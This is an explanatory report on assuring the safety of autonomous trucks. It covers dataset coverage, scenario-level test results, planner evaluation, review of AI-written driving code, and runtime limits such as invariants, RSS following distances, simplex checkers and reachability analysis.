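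Completeness is difficult to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added condition. For a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some cannot occur in practice. A highway truck would need further dimensions for distance, speed and road layout.

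Published truck data shows how few recordings may cover a rare combination of conditions. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,828 short recordings that a truck from Torc made over two years in eight US states. Of these, 3,285 are from daytime, 367 from night, 122 from dusk and 54 from dawn. About 10 percent have rain or other precipitation. If precipitation is equally common at night, only about 37 recordings combine it with darkness, and few of those are likely to include a stalled car. TruckDrive is a research dataset, so it does not show what data Torc uses to train its own trucks' software. But any developer can produce the same counts for its own data, and an outsider can ask for them.

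Developers can fill gaps in the data by collecting more recordings or creating artificial ones. Paterson and colleagues add synthetic images when the data in their example include too little heavy rain. This works only if the synthetic rain affects the model as real rain does, which engineers can test on a smaller set of real images.

Aurora then runs a slower, offline version of its driving software over the recordings to draft labels, which people check. Unlike the software on the truck, the offline version can use data recorded after the moment it is labelling. A car that is a faint cluster of points at 300 metres is obvious at 50 metres, so the software can trace it back and label it in the earlier frames.

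The labelling software and the driving software may miss the same objects. If neither detects a dark car, a person reviewing the draft labels will see no box around it and may well approve the picture. A sensible precaution is to have people label a random sample without seeing the draft, and to count how often their labels differ from the software's.

### Results by scenario type

Suppose a model passes 99.9 percent of 100,000 test cases, and engineers find that 60 of the 100 failures involve stopped vehicles at night.

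| Scenario type | Cases | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicles at night | 300 | 60 | 80% |
| Everything else | 99,700 | 40 | 99.96% |
| All cases | 100,000 | 100 | 99.9% |

The model fails one in five of the night cases, about 500 times its failure rate elsewhere. This barely lowers the overall score because the night cases make up only 0.3 percent of the test. A developer who deleted them would raise the score to 99.96 percent without making the truck any safer.

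The overall pass rate can also rise while the model gets worse at the dangerous cases. Suppose a retrained model fails 70 of the night cases and 10 of the others. Its overall pass rate rises to 99.92 percent, but its pass rate for stopped vehicles at night falls to about 77 percent.

A pass rate measured on only a few cases can be misleading. With 300 cases, the true pass rate probably lies between 75 and 84 percent, which is precise enough to reject the model. If the test had only ten such cases and the model passed them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A table of results should therefore give the number of cases beside every percentage.

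The choice of groups can also hide a problem. If engineers merged the night cases with several thousand easy daytime ones under "stopped vehicles", the problem would change the group's result by only about one percentage point. The hazard analysis is the best guide to which groups to separate, and engineers should choose the groups before they see the results.

Test results for a truck should be listed separately by distance. Ghilotti and colleagues tested leading research models on TruckDrive and found that performance on 3D perception tasks fell by 31 to 99 percent beyond 150 metres. The requirement for the unlit car starts at 300 metres. The models' designers worked mainly with short-range city data, so commercial systems may do much better, but a single score averaged over all distances would not show whether they do.

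### Comparison with expert drivers

Engineers often measure how far the planner's path lies from the path an expert took in the same recording. This is an open-loop test, because the planner's path does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the simulated truck follows the planner's path, and the planner then computes its next path from the resulting situation.

Open-loop scores are easy to produce but can mislead. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores barely changed after researchers removed the planner's perception input. A vehicle's current speed and direction predict most ordinary driving, so a planner can score well on a straight road without responding to anything on it. *Sequence of Expert* reports that the planners that imitate best often don't drive best in closed loop.

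In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a path with a small error can still stall the vehicle or lead it into a conflict. They left a learned car planner unchanged and added software that refines its paths and controls how the car follows them. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and average route completion rose from 56 to 72 percent. The learned model was the same in both tests, so measuring how far its paths were from the expert's could not have predicted the difference.

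Comparing the planner with expert drivers is more useful for finding cases to examine. If the experts braked for a stalled car at 250 metres and the planner did not brake until 120 metres, an engineer should look at the recording. For a truck, the comparison should include clearance, braking force and the tilt of the load, since a path only half a metre from the expert's could pass too close to the car.

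### Tracing a failure to its cause

Engineers can use the intermediate results of a modular design to trace a failure. In Bagnell's example, an Aurora truck fails to move off at a green light, and engineers replay the recording and work through the possible causes.

1. Did the software detect the traffic light at all?
2. If it did, did it read the colour correctly?
3. If the colour was right, did it wrongly predict that another driver would run a red light and cross the truck's path?
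4. If that prediction was also reasonable, did the planner make a bad decision?

If the software detects a traffic light but classifies green as red, engineers collect similar images, retrain the component that classifies the light's color, test it on new examples and check that the truck now moves off on green. They also investigate why their earlier tests missed the error.

Aurora claims that checking each prediction separately takes exponentially less test data, because engineers can check the colour of a light without trying every arrangement of traffic around it. The claim is plausible as long as the traffic does not affect how well the software reads the light, which would not hold if a tall trailer hid half of the signal. Separate checks can also miss failures in how the parts work together, such as when the planner waits for a gap until it is too late to brake.

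Engineers can test for misleading cues by changing the input. In the warning triangle example, they could delete the triangles from a recorded scene and see whether the planner still slows down for the car. Guo and colleagues' method, CADET, automates this kind of test. It removes each detected object in turn and measures how far the planned path moves. Separately, it uses the object's position, speed and type to estimate whether the object could physically matter. An object that strongly affects the path but, by this estimate, could not matter may be a misleading cue.

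On artificial scenes in which the researchers knew the right answer, CADET scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cues and false alarms, compared with 0.50 for the next-best method. On real car data, relevant road users had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the planner as irrelevant ones, but in individual frames an irrelevant road user sometimes moved the path as much as a relevant one. When the researchers suppressed the suspect objects, the standard open-loop scores changed by less than 0.1 metres, so comparison with expert paths would not have revealed the problem. CADET relies on the list of objects from perception, so it cannot help with a car that perception missed.

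### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No dataset covers everything, so some developers add a monitor that looks for inputs unlike the training data. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one such method, a version of SafeML for software that reads traffic signs. The monitor compares the colour values in a new image with those in the training images. It measures how much one set of values would have to shift to match the other, which is called the Wasserstein distance. It then resamples the data many times to estimate how often so large a distance would arise by chance. If that would happen 1 percent of the time or less, the vehicle stops relying on the sign reader and switches to simpler cruise control.

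The paper gives two versions of the rule, and the choice between them affects how often it raises an alarm. The formula flags an image if any of the three colour channels falls below the limit, but a sentence beside it requires all three to do so. The researchers tested the method in a simulated convoy behind a human-driven vehicle, which is very different from a driverless truck on an interstate.

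The unlit car would be hard for a monitor like this to detect because it covers few pixels and the rest of the image looks like any other dark road. A vivid sunset, however, may set off an alarm even though it doesn't impair the truck's vision. False alarms that keep making the truck slow down or stop create hazards of their own. Developers can measure both errors by leaving a known condition, such as snow, out of the training data, then counting how many snowy images the monitor misses and how many ordinary images it flags.

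### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for organising checks like these into an argument that a learned component is safe enough for its role. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version at the University of York as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS has six stages, which Paterson and colleagues illustrate with the stop-sign detector.

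| Stage | Work on the stop-sign detector |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Require it to detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | Turn this into a minimum model score that must hold in the listed rain, fog and light |
| 3. Data | Specify and check separate data for development, internal tests and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train several models, record the decisions and weigh missed signs against false ones |
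| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on difficult cases that its developers have not used |
| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the vehicle's own computer and plan how to monitor the model in use |

The separate verification data in stage 5 is especially valuable because developers who see the same test cases after every training run will gradually tune the model to them, even without meaning to. Stage 6 is easy to neglect, but it matters because engineers often compress a model to fit the vehicle's computer, which can make it less accurate.

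AMLAS gives developers a structure but leaves them to choose and justify the numbers. This needs care because, if engineers average over all signs, a detector could meet the example's 95 percent target by detecting 95 percent of signs in every frame in which they appear and never detecting the rest. A limit on signs missed completely would prevent this.

AMLAS also takes work. The process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applied it to a pedestrian emergency braking system. Paterson and colleagues say it mainly suits models that learn from labelled examples for perception and prediction, so it fits a truck's object detector better than its planner.

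Imrie and colleagues adapted the method for reinforcement learning. They replaced the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and an independent team writes the verification plan. Reviewers judge whole sequences of actions because a single steering command may be neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The demonstration uses a small simulated vehicle that must reach its goal at least 60 percent of the time, so it illustrates the procedure but provides no evidence about trucks.

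### What human reviewers can establish

Reviewers can check which recordings were used to train a model, whether a sample of labels is correct and how the model performed on each group of tests. They can replay a failure and find the first wrong prediction. They can also change one thing in a scene and see whether the truck's path changes.

Engineers cannot conclude from a model's weights that the truck will always slow down for an unlit car. Bagnell compares this to questioning a person, who may be able to say "I thought the light was red" but not explain why. Mathematical proofs can show that small changes to an image will not alter a model's output, but Paterson and colleagues say these methods do not yet scale to many networks that industry uses.

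Some newer driving models produce written reasons for their actions, but reviewers still need to check those reasons. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is still unclear whether such models drive better because of causal reasoning or because of shortcuts in the language. If a model's output gives a stalled car as the reason for slowing down, a reviewer can remove the car from the scene and run the model again. If the truck still slows down, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

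Reviewers also cannot predict everything that retraining will change. A programmer who corrects one function can usually tell which other functions depend on it, but retraining a model on extra night-time recordings may alter any of its weights. The new version may handle stalled cars and yet be worse at work zones. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests for every scenario type, and the retrained model needs new approval before it goes onto a truck.

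## Reviewing driving code written with AI tools

A new release of a truck's software contains new program code as well as retrained models, and at some companies AI tools now write most of that code. Reviewers can read this code, unlike a learned planner, but they may no longer have time to.

### How much of the code AI writes

The best-known figure for how much driving code AI writes rests on one spoken sentence from Mary Barra, chief executive of the carmaker General Motors (GM). On an earnings call on 28 April 2026, she said that "nearly 90% of the code written by our autonomy team is generated by AI". *GM's Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a podcast episode, includes the remark. *GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Is Training On '100 Years Of Human Driving'* (Kothari, 2026) and Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026) reported it. Barra's *Q1 2026 Letter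 to Shareholders* (2026), which GM published the same day, does not include the figure.

In an interview for Fortune's *GM CEO Mary Barra wants you to buy self-driving cars* (2026), Barra was talking about cars. GM has left the robotaxi business, and she said the company was concentrating on personal vehicles. Her team is developing a version of Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, that would let drivers take their eyes off the road on highways from 2028. In April the new version had only recently started supervised road tests, so nobody yet knows how its code performs when customers use it.

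Barra did not explain how GM calculates the figure. It may include test scripts, simulation tools and code that engineers later rewrote. A team could reach 90 percent whether people wrote all the braking logic by hand or AI wrote it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of code changes that a customer-support software firm labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026. This similar figure makes Barra's claim more plausible, although labelling whole changes is less precise than counting lines.

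Aurora and Kodiak do not appear to have published a comparable figure for their trucks. A freight customer who wants one would have to ask the companies, and should ask separately about code that runs on the truck.

### What language models get wrong in driving functions

*Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on four driving functions for cars. The researchers, from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, gave each model a description of each function and of the software it had to connect to. Each model wrote each function 20 times. The researchers then ran the programs in a traffic simulator without manual correction.

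The simulator had seven scenarios. In three of them, another vehicle cuts in and immediately brakes, leaving the program 0.4 seconds to start braking, less than a skilled driver needs to react. Two more add a third vehicle that blocks the way out. The last two test whether the program brakes or swerves unnecessarily, for example because of a vehicle on a parallel road. A program succeeded only if it passed all the tests for its function and broke none of the general requirements, such as staying on the road.

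| Function | GPT-4, successes out of 20 | Best of the five open models |
|---|---|---|
| Brake above a set speed | 20 | 17 |
| Move right if another vehicle is in the lane | 18 | 2 at most |
| Adapt speed to the vehicle ahead | 6 | 3 |
| Change lanes to avoid an imminent collision | 1 | 0 |

These rates are rough because each function had only 20 attempts. One success in 20 is compatible with a true success rate from about 0.1 to 25 percent.

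Many of the open models' failures would waste a reviewer's time but pose little danger, because the program did not compile or the model returned an explanation instead of code. Other faults are easier to miss. To calculate the time to a collision, most models divided by the difference in speed between two vehicles, and the program crashed when that difference was zero. CodeGemma often treated the first car in the object list as the one ahead without checking where it was. Some programs requested the same lane change in two successive steps, so the vehicle moved two lanes and left the road. Two of Mistral's programs reversed the speed instead of braking.

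GPT-4's programs nearly always ran, but some failed because of badly chosen thresholds. For example, a safe distance set too short made the vehicle change lanes too late. The researchers had left these values out of the instructions because a hint could have led the models towards one solution.

The pass rates are out of date. The strongest model in the test was a version of GPT-4 from April 2024, and no model could use its test results to try again. He and colleagues note that practitioners and independent evaluators saw the models released in November 2025 and February 2026 as a sudden, large improvement in coding. The findings about kinds of fault will probably hold for longer than the pass rates, at least where the faults come from missing information. Even a much better model cannot work out a loaded truck's safe following distance without braking data.

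Nouri's thesis extends this work to code developed through a conversation, with a simulator in the loop. It applies the method only to rule-based software and handles learned components separately, by generating training data for them.

### A review procedure

Good reviews of AI-written code follow much the same steps as reviews of any safety-related code, but engineers have to settle the first two steps before the tool writes any code.

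1. Engineers classify the code by the worst harm it could cause, starting from the ASIL ratings in the hazard analysis. A function that triggers braking needs every step below. A script that sorts training data never runs on the truck, but it could discard the night-time recordings, so someone should check its output. A tool that colours charts needs very little.
2. They link every requirement to the code that meets it and to a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it deserves suspicion. In six of its programs, one model in the study by Nouri and colleagues included a test case that nobody had asked for.
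3. They run static analysis, in which software examines the code without executing it. It can flag a possible division by zero or a variable that never receives a value.
4. Someone who has not seen the code writes tests from the requirement.
5. The code runs in simulation with the rest of the driving software, including runs in which its inputs arrive late or not at all.
6. A named engineer who understands the function, and has the authority to refuse it, approves the change.

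Nouri and colleagues recommend running the automatic checks before any person reads the code. For the emergency lane change, reviewers would then have had to read only one of the 120 programs.

### A braking function that passes its tests

Suppose a language model writes the following function, which decides whether a truck has to brake for a stationary obstacle.

```
def must_brake(gap, speed):
    v = speed / 3.6              # km/h to m/s
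    stopping = v * 1.0 + v**2 / (2 * 1.64)
    return gap < stopping + 5
```

The gap is in metres. Like the requirement for the unlit car, the stopping distance assumes one second of response time and half the federal minimum braking, which is 1.64 m/s². The last line adds a 5-metre margin.

The model also writes three tests. At 105 km/h (65 mph), the truck must brake for an obstacle 200 metres away but not for one 400 metres away. A truck standing still 50 metres from an obstacle does not need to brake. The function passes all three tests, which together run every line of it.

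However, the rest of the truck's software supplies speed in metres per second. At 65 mph the function receives the number 29, divides it by 3.6 and works out the stopping distance for a truck moving at 8 m/s. It calls for braking 33 metres from the obstacle instead of about 290. After the one-second response delay, the truck has 4 metres left to brake and hits the obstacle at almost full speed.

Ordinary static analysis would miss this error because it treats both speeds as plain numbers. It could catch the error if the developers had given each unit its own data type, so that code mixing two units would not compile. Otherwise, the independent tests should catch it. A tester working from the interface document enters a speed of 29 and a gap of 200, and the function wrongly returns that the truck need not brake. Simulation may not reveal the fault if the planner normally slows the truck long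 before this function is needed, so engineers should switch off that early slowing in some runs.

Even with the unit corrected, the function has a second fault because it never checks how old the gap measurement is. If perception stops updating for half a second, the truck travels 14.5 metres while the recorded gap stays the same. In the worst case, the truck starts braking 14.5 metres too late, uses up the 5-metre margin and hits the obstacle at about 12 mph. Tests that supply only a gap and a speed cannot expose this fault. If a requirement limits the age of the data, tracing can expose it, because nothing in the function corresponds to that requirement. A simulation in which engineers freeze the object list would also expose it.

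The approving engineer should still ask where the value of 1.64 came from. It may be wrong for the steepest slope in the ODD, and every test that uses the same value would pass anyway.

### Where the ISO 26262 rules fit

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software development, and it applies to ordinary code in the truck whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Engineers derive software requirements from the safety goals, design the architecture and each unit, and then verify the code with methods that become stricter as the ASIL rises. For ASIL D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking function contains a single condition, so its three original tests fully meet that measure. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercised, so it cannot reveal that the tester expected the wrong answer.

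Part 6 of the standard fits less well when an AI tool changes the order of the work. It has engineers design a unit before they write it, so that reviewers can compare the code with an earlier statement of what it should do. If a tool writes the code first and the design document afterwards, the two will probably match even if both are based on the same misreading of the requirement.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers confidence in software tools. Engineers first ask whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. They then judge how likely the rest of the process is to prevent or catch that error. From these two assessments, they assign a tool confidence level (TCL) from 1 to 3. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At higher levels, the developer needs evidence about the tool itself, for example from validating it or evaluating how its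 maker developed it.

This scheme works well for a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. A given version normally produces the same output from the same input, and a test suite can check it against the programming language's definition. A language model is much harder to qualify. With the same instructions for the emergency lane change, GPT-4 wrote one program that passed and 19 that failed. The supplier may also replace the model, and no specification defines the correct output for every request.

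A developer can instead aim for TCL1 by arguing that later checks would catch almost any error the tool makes. This is reasonable, but the argument then depends entirely on those checks. An AI tool that reviews code or writes tests could itself fail to detect an error, so it needs its own assessment under the same rules. The argument is weakest when the same language model writes the code, the tests and the review.

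### Whether human review is enough

A developer may respond to these concerns by saying that a person reviews every change. A study by He and colleagues shows how hard that is to keep up. It followed 802 developers at the customer-support firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

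The firm eventually reached its target, but the number of reviewers did not keep pace.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

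Because the total number of pull requests tripled, the falling percentages understate the growth in pull requests that no person reviewed. Their number rose roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers were working harder. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines.

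A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read it carefully, and He and colleagues did not measure how many faults reviewers found. But people can overlook small errors. In the preprint by Nouri and colleagues, the first driving task is to brake when the speed exceeds "10 m/s2", a speed given in units of acceleration, and a figure caption repeats the mistake. It is harmless there, but it is the same kind of error as the one in the braking function.

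A truck developer can measure how well its reviewers catch faults. Nouri and colleagues suggest slipping programs that have already failed into the review queue to see whether engineers reject them, partly to keep reviewers from growing complacent. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, their measured detection rate is 70 percent, although the true rate could be from about 46 to 88 percent. The planted faults should resemble the faults that matter, since a reviewer who spots every syntax error may still miss code that uses outdated data. The developer must also make sure the planted code never reaches a truck.

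### Whether automated checks can make up the difference

Evidence from the customer-support firm somewhat supports the view that automated checks can absorb the extra volume. Human review became thinner, yet the share of changes that undid earlier ones did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated checks can also examine every line of every change without tiring.

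He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out a slower decline. Their measures do not count defects or incidents directly. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew faster than pull requests overall, and the data cannot show whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new AI-written ones. The firm may also have used AI more for safer changes.

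The result is even less reassuring for a truck. Customers use business software all day, so they are likely to notice a serious fault quickly. The truck code that handles a frozen object list may not run for months, and nobody will undo a faulty change to it until someone notices the fault.

How likely a program is to be correct after passing its tests also depends on how often the tool gets that kind of task right. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 10 percent of faulty ones. The table shows what happens when a model writes 1,000 programs.

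| Correct programs | Faulty programs that pass | Faulty share of all that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10 | 1% |
| 50 | 95 | 66% |

The tests are the same in both rows. When the model rarely gets a task right, generating many programs and keeping the ones that pass can leave a reviewer with mostly faulty code that happens to satisfy the tests. Difficult functions therefore need stronger tests and closer human review than easy ones, even if every program under review has passed.

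It makes sense to run automated checks on all of a truck's code and reserve human attention for code that could cause a collision. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and monitoring the changes that people no longer read. A truck developer can base that decision on the code's ASIL. A firm-wide review rate is of little use to an outsider, because careful reviews of harmless changes can hide hurried reviews of the braking code.

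### Tests written by the same model

Automated tests add little protection if they share the code's mistakes. In the braking example, the model wrote the function as if speed arrived in km/h and then entered 105 as the speed in the tests, so the tests showed only that the function worked under that mistaken assumption.

If the model that wrote the code also writes its tests, the tests may repeat the model's misunderstanding of a requirement and fail to catch it. Suppose 10 functions in 1,000 contain such a misunderstanding. If independent tests miss one in ten of these errors, about one faulty function in 1,000 passes. If the model's tests repeat the misunderstanding nine times out of ten, about nine pass, almost as many as with no tests. These numbers are invented, but a developer can estimate the real ones by comparing what each set of tests catches.

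Using a different language model to write the tests may help catch mistakes, though two models trained on similar code can easily make the same assumption about units. Tests are more independent when they use information that the first model did not produce, such as units from the interface document and stopping distances measured on a loaded truck. An AI tool can still suggest unusual cases or write the routine parts of a test, as long as a person checks the expected answers against those sources.

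Engineers can also check the tests through mutation testing, which means putting deliberate faults into a copy of the code. They might change a plus to a minus, or remove the division by 3.6 from the braking function. One of the original three tests would catch that last change. At 105 m/s the function would call for braking at about 3,470 metres, so the test that expects no braking at 400 metres would fail. But that test enforces the wrong unit. Mutation testing shows how sensitive the tests are to changes in the code, but engineers still need the requirement to know which version is right.

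The version history often shows who or what wrote each file, and when. If the same tool wrote the braking function and its tests together, the auditor should ask for a second set of tests, written by someone working only from the requirement.

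## Keeping the planner within fixed limits

Training, testing and code review make dangerous decisions rarer, but the planner can still make one. Developers therefore add limits that apply whatever the planner has learned. They can add them at four points, and the table gives an example of each for the unlit car that sits partly in the truck's lane.

| Where the limit applies | What it does about the stalled car | How it can fail |
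|---|---|---|
| Proposing paths | Leaves out swerves that would tip a loaded truck | The software assumes the wrong load |
| Ranking paths | Rules out a lane change into another vehicle | Perception has missed that vehicle |
| After the planner's choice | A separate checker rejects a path that passes too close | The checker brakes for a harmless object |
| During training | Penalises near misses in simulation | The real situation differs from the simulated ones |

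### Aurora's proposer-ranker cycle

Aurora calls its combination of invariants and learning from expert drivers Verifiable AI. According to Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, the company uses invariants for clear rules, such as stopping at a red light. Recordings of human drivers can teach the wrong habit for such rules, because many people roll through stop signs. The company uses learning for decisions without a clear rule, such as moving into a barely big enough gap in the next lane, where a driver has to judge whether the car behind is making room.

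The invariants take effect inside a repeating cycle, which Bagnell describes.

1. The software takes in the latest sensor data, together with its own earlier decisions and the recent movements of other road users.
2. The proposer generates a broad set of possible paths. It leaves out any path that the truck's steering, throttle and brakes could not follow.
3. The ranker scores each path with the learned reward and applies the invariants. One of them is that the truck must not avoid a collision by causing another.
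4. The software selects the highest-ranked path, and the truck starts to follow it.
5. New sensor data arrives and the cycle begins again, many times a second.

In the earlier example, changing lanes had a reward of 3 and slowing down behind the stalled car had a reward of 1. If another car is now in the left lane, an invariant rules out the lane change, so the truck slows down. The learned reward for changing lanes would probably drop too, since experts don't steer into other cars. The invariant therefore matters most in cases the recordings don't cover.

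A developer can build an invariant as a veto or as a large penalty. If every proposal breaks a rule, a veto may leave the truck with no path. With a penalty, the truck takes the least bad proposal, but a high learned reward could outweigh a penalty set too low. Bagnell does not say which method Aurora uses, or what the truck does when no proposal passes.

In computer science, an invariant is a property that is true at the start and that every later step preserves. If the truck is on the roadway now, and every path the software accepts stays on the roadway, the truck should never leave it. This argument fails if the software looks only a short way ahead. A truck can approach a bend too fast while its path for the next two seconds is still on the road, and then have no drivable path that stays on it. The check has to reach far enough ahead for the truck to slow down, given its actual brakes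 and load.

Invariants also depend on perception. Bagnell points out that nobody can write the rule "don't depart the roadway" unless the software explicitly represents where the roadway is. If spray hides the road edge and the software places it a metre too far to the right, a path can pass the software's check and still take the truck onto the verge.

### Deriving a safe following distance

Some limits are calculated with a formula. The best known is the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It is the smallest gap at which a following vehicle can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

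The formula assumes the worst case for both vehicles. The truck starts at speed *v* and the lead vehicle at speed *u*. The truck accelerates at rate *a* for a short response time *t*, then brakes at *b*, the weakest braking its developer will count on. The lead vehicle brakes at *B*, the strongest braking expected of it.

1. During the response time, the truck covers *vt* + ½*at*².
2. Its speed is then *v* + *at*, and braking to a standstill takes a further (*v* + *at*)² ÷ 2*b*.
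3. The lead vehicle stops after *u*² ÷ 2*B*.
4. The gap must make up the difference:

> gap = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. When the lead vehicle brakes harder, comparing the stopping points is enough, because the two vehicles are closest either at the start or once both have stopped. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the same formula but attributes the acceleration to the lead vehicle. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, correctly attributes it to the rear vehicle.

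In the next table, both vehicles travel at 65 mph (29.06 m/s). The rear vehicle accelerates at 0.5 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, and the lead vehicle brakes at 8 m/s².

| | Truck braking at 4 m/s² | Car braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response | 14.6 m | 14.6 m |
| Braking distance | 107.4 m | 61.4 m |
| Lead vehicle's braking distance | −52.8 m | −52.8 m |
| Required gap | 69 m | 23 m |

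The truck needs three times the car's gap, or about 2.4 seconds of driving. All of these inputs are assumptions, and the gap is sensitive to them. If the truck brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4, the gap grows from 69 to 105 metres. The federal minimum for brakes works out at about 3.3 m/s², so a developer who assumes 4 m/s² needs evidence that its loaded trucks brake better than the law requires.

The other RSS rules are harder to reduce to numbers. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) lists them as not cutting in recklessly, treating right of way as something others give, being careful where the view is blocked, and avoiding a crash if a safe manoeuvre can prevent it. Where a bend blocks the view, for example, somebody still has to decide how fast a hidden vehicle might come round it.

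RSS is meant to guarantee that a vehicle does not cause a collision, but the vehicle can still be in one. If the truck brakes and a car runs into its trailer, the truck has still followed the rule. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that the guarantee also depends on correct measurements. A gap that is safe on a flat, dry road is too short on an icy hill, and keeping the longer gap everywhere would leave much more space than necessary. The paper proposes dividing the ODD into small regions with their own limits. The truck then has to detect which region it is in, and it would apply the wrong limits if it missed a patch of ice.

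### Run-time checkers and the simplex design

While the truck drives, a run-time checker tests each path the planner chooses and can reject or replace it. Many checkers follow the simplex design, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller. The high-performance controller, often a learned one, normally drives. If a monitor finds that a safety condition is under threat, the simpler baseline controller takes over.

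The monitor has to switch to the backup controller early enough for the truck to stop. For a stationary car, the last term of the RSS formula is zero, and the truck with 4 m/s² brakes needs about 122 metres. If the monitor switches only when the car is 100 metres away, the truck will hit the car at about 30 mph, even with a perfect backup controller.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) states the condition formally. There must be a set of situations in which the backup always has a safe action that keeps the truck in the set. The truck must start inside the set, and the monitor must never approve an unsafe action. If all of this holds, the truck stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes, so nobody has to prove anything about the neural network.

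Their backup finds obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm. Engineers can work out from the sensor's geometry that the algorithm is certain to detect any object at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the settings. If, for illustration, *k* is 0.005 and *b* is 0.1 metres, the algorithm will always detect a car 1.4 metres high within 260 metres, but a piece of tyre 20 cm high only within 20 metres. To be sure of stopping for the tyre, the truck could drive no faster than about 24 mph. A developer who wants highway speeds has to leave small debris out of the guarantee and handle it another way.

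The proof also assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues argue that it extends to obstacles moving away from the vehicle, and so to highways with physically separated oncoming traffic. Vehicles that cross the truck's path remain an open problem, and these seem to include a car that cuts in just ahead.

An earlier version of Bansal and colleagues' design could respond only with a full stop, even for an obstacle in the next lane. In the 2026 version, the backup also uses the learned model's lane lines. It brakes for obstacles in its own lane and only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes. Before taking over, it can also send the planner the limit that a path would break, so that the planner can try again. They report that these changes reduced needless braking, but they tested the lane-line version only in simulated scenes with a parked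 obstacle and no other traffic.

A checker also needs a fallback for when no path passes. The system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes, but this braking has not passed the check that other paths must pass. In the framework that Hu and colleagues tested on simulated cars, the car follows the middle of its route at its current speed, subject to a separate radar-based speed limit and emergency braking. Both designs provide the least assurance when no path passes the check.

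### Reachability analysis

A planner usually relies on a forecast of what another driver will probably do. In reachability analysis, engineers replace the forecast with the set of everything the other vehicle could do. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes forward from backward analysis. A forward analysis starts from the present and computes every state that could follow. A backward analysis starts from an unsafe state, such as a collision, and computes every state that could lead to it.

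Suppose a car beside the truck is also travelling at 65 mph, and could brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s². The table gives the stretch of road where the car could be, measured from its present position.

| Time from now | Nearest possible position | Farthest possible position | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 25 m | 31 m | 6 m |
| 3 seconds | 51 m | 101 m | 50 m |
| 5 seconds | 53 m | 183 m | 130 m |

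The truck cannot collide with another road user if its path never overlaps the set of positions that road user could reach at the same moment. This guarantee holds only if the sets include everything other road users can do, perception has detected every road user, and the truck follows its path closely. The method also makes the truck cautious. A tractor-trailer takes several seconds to change lanes, and with a few cars nearby, sets 130 metres long would cover the whole road ahead, so the truck would never change lanes in traffic.

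Developers can shrink the sets by assuming that other road users obey the law. *SanDRA* (2025), which applies reachability analysis to driving decisions from a language model, counts only legally feasible movements. The software also keeps a fail-safe plan ready that leads to a state in which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. Smaller sets make lane changes possible again, but the guarantee no longer holds if another driver breaks the assumed rules.

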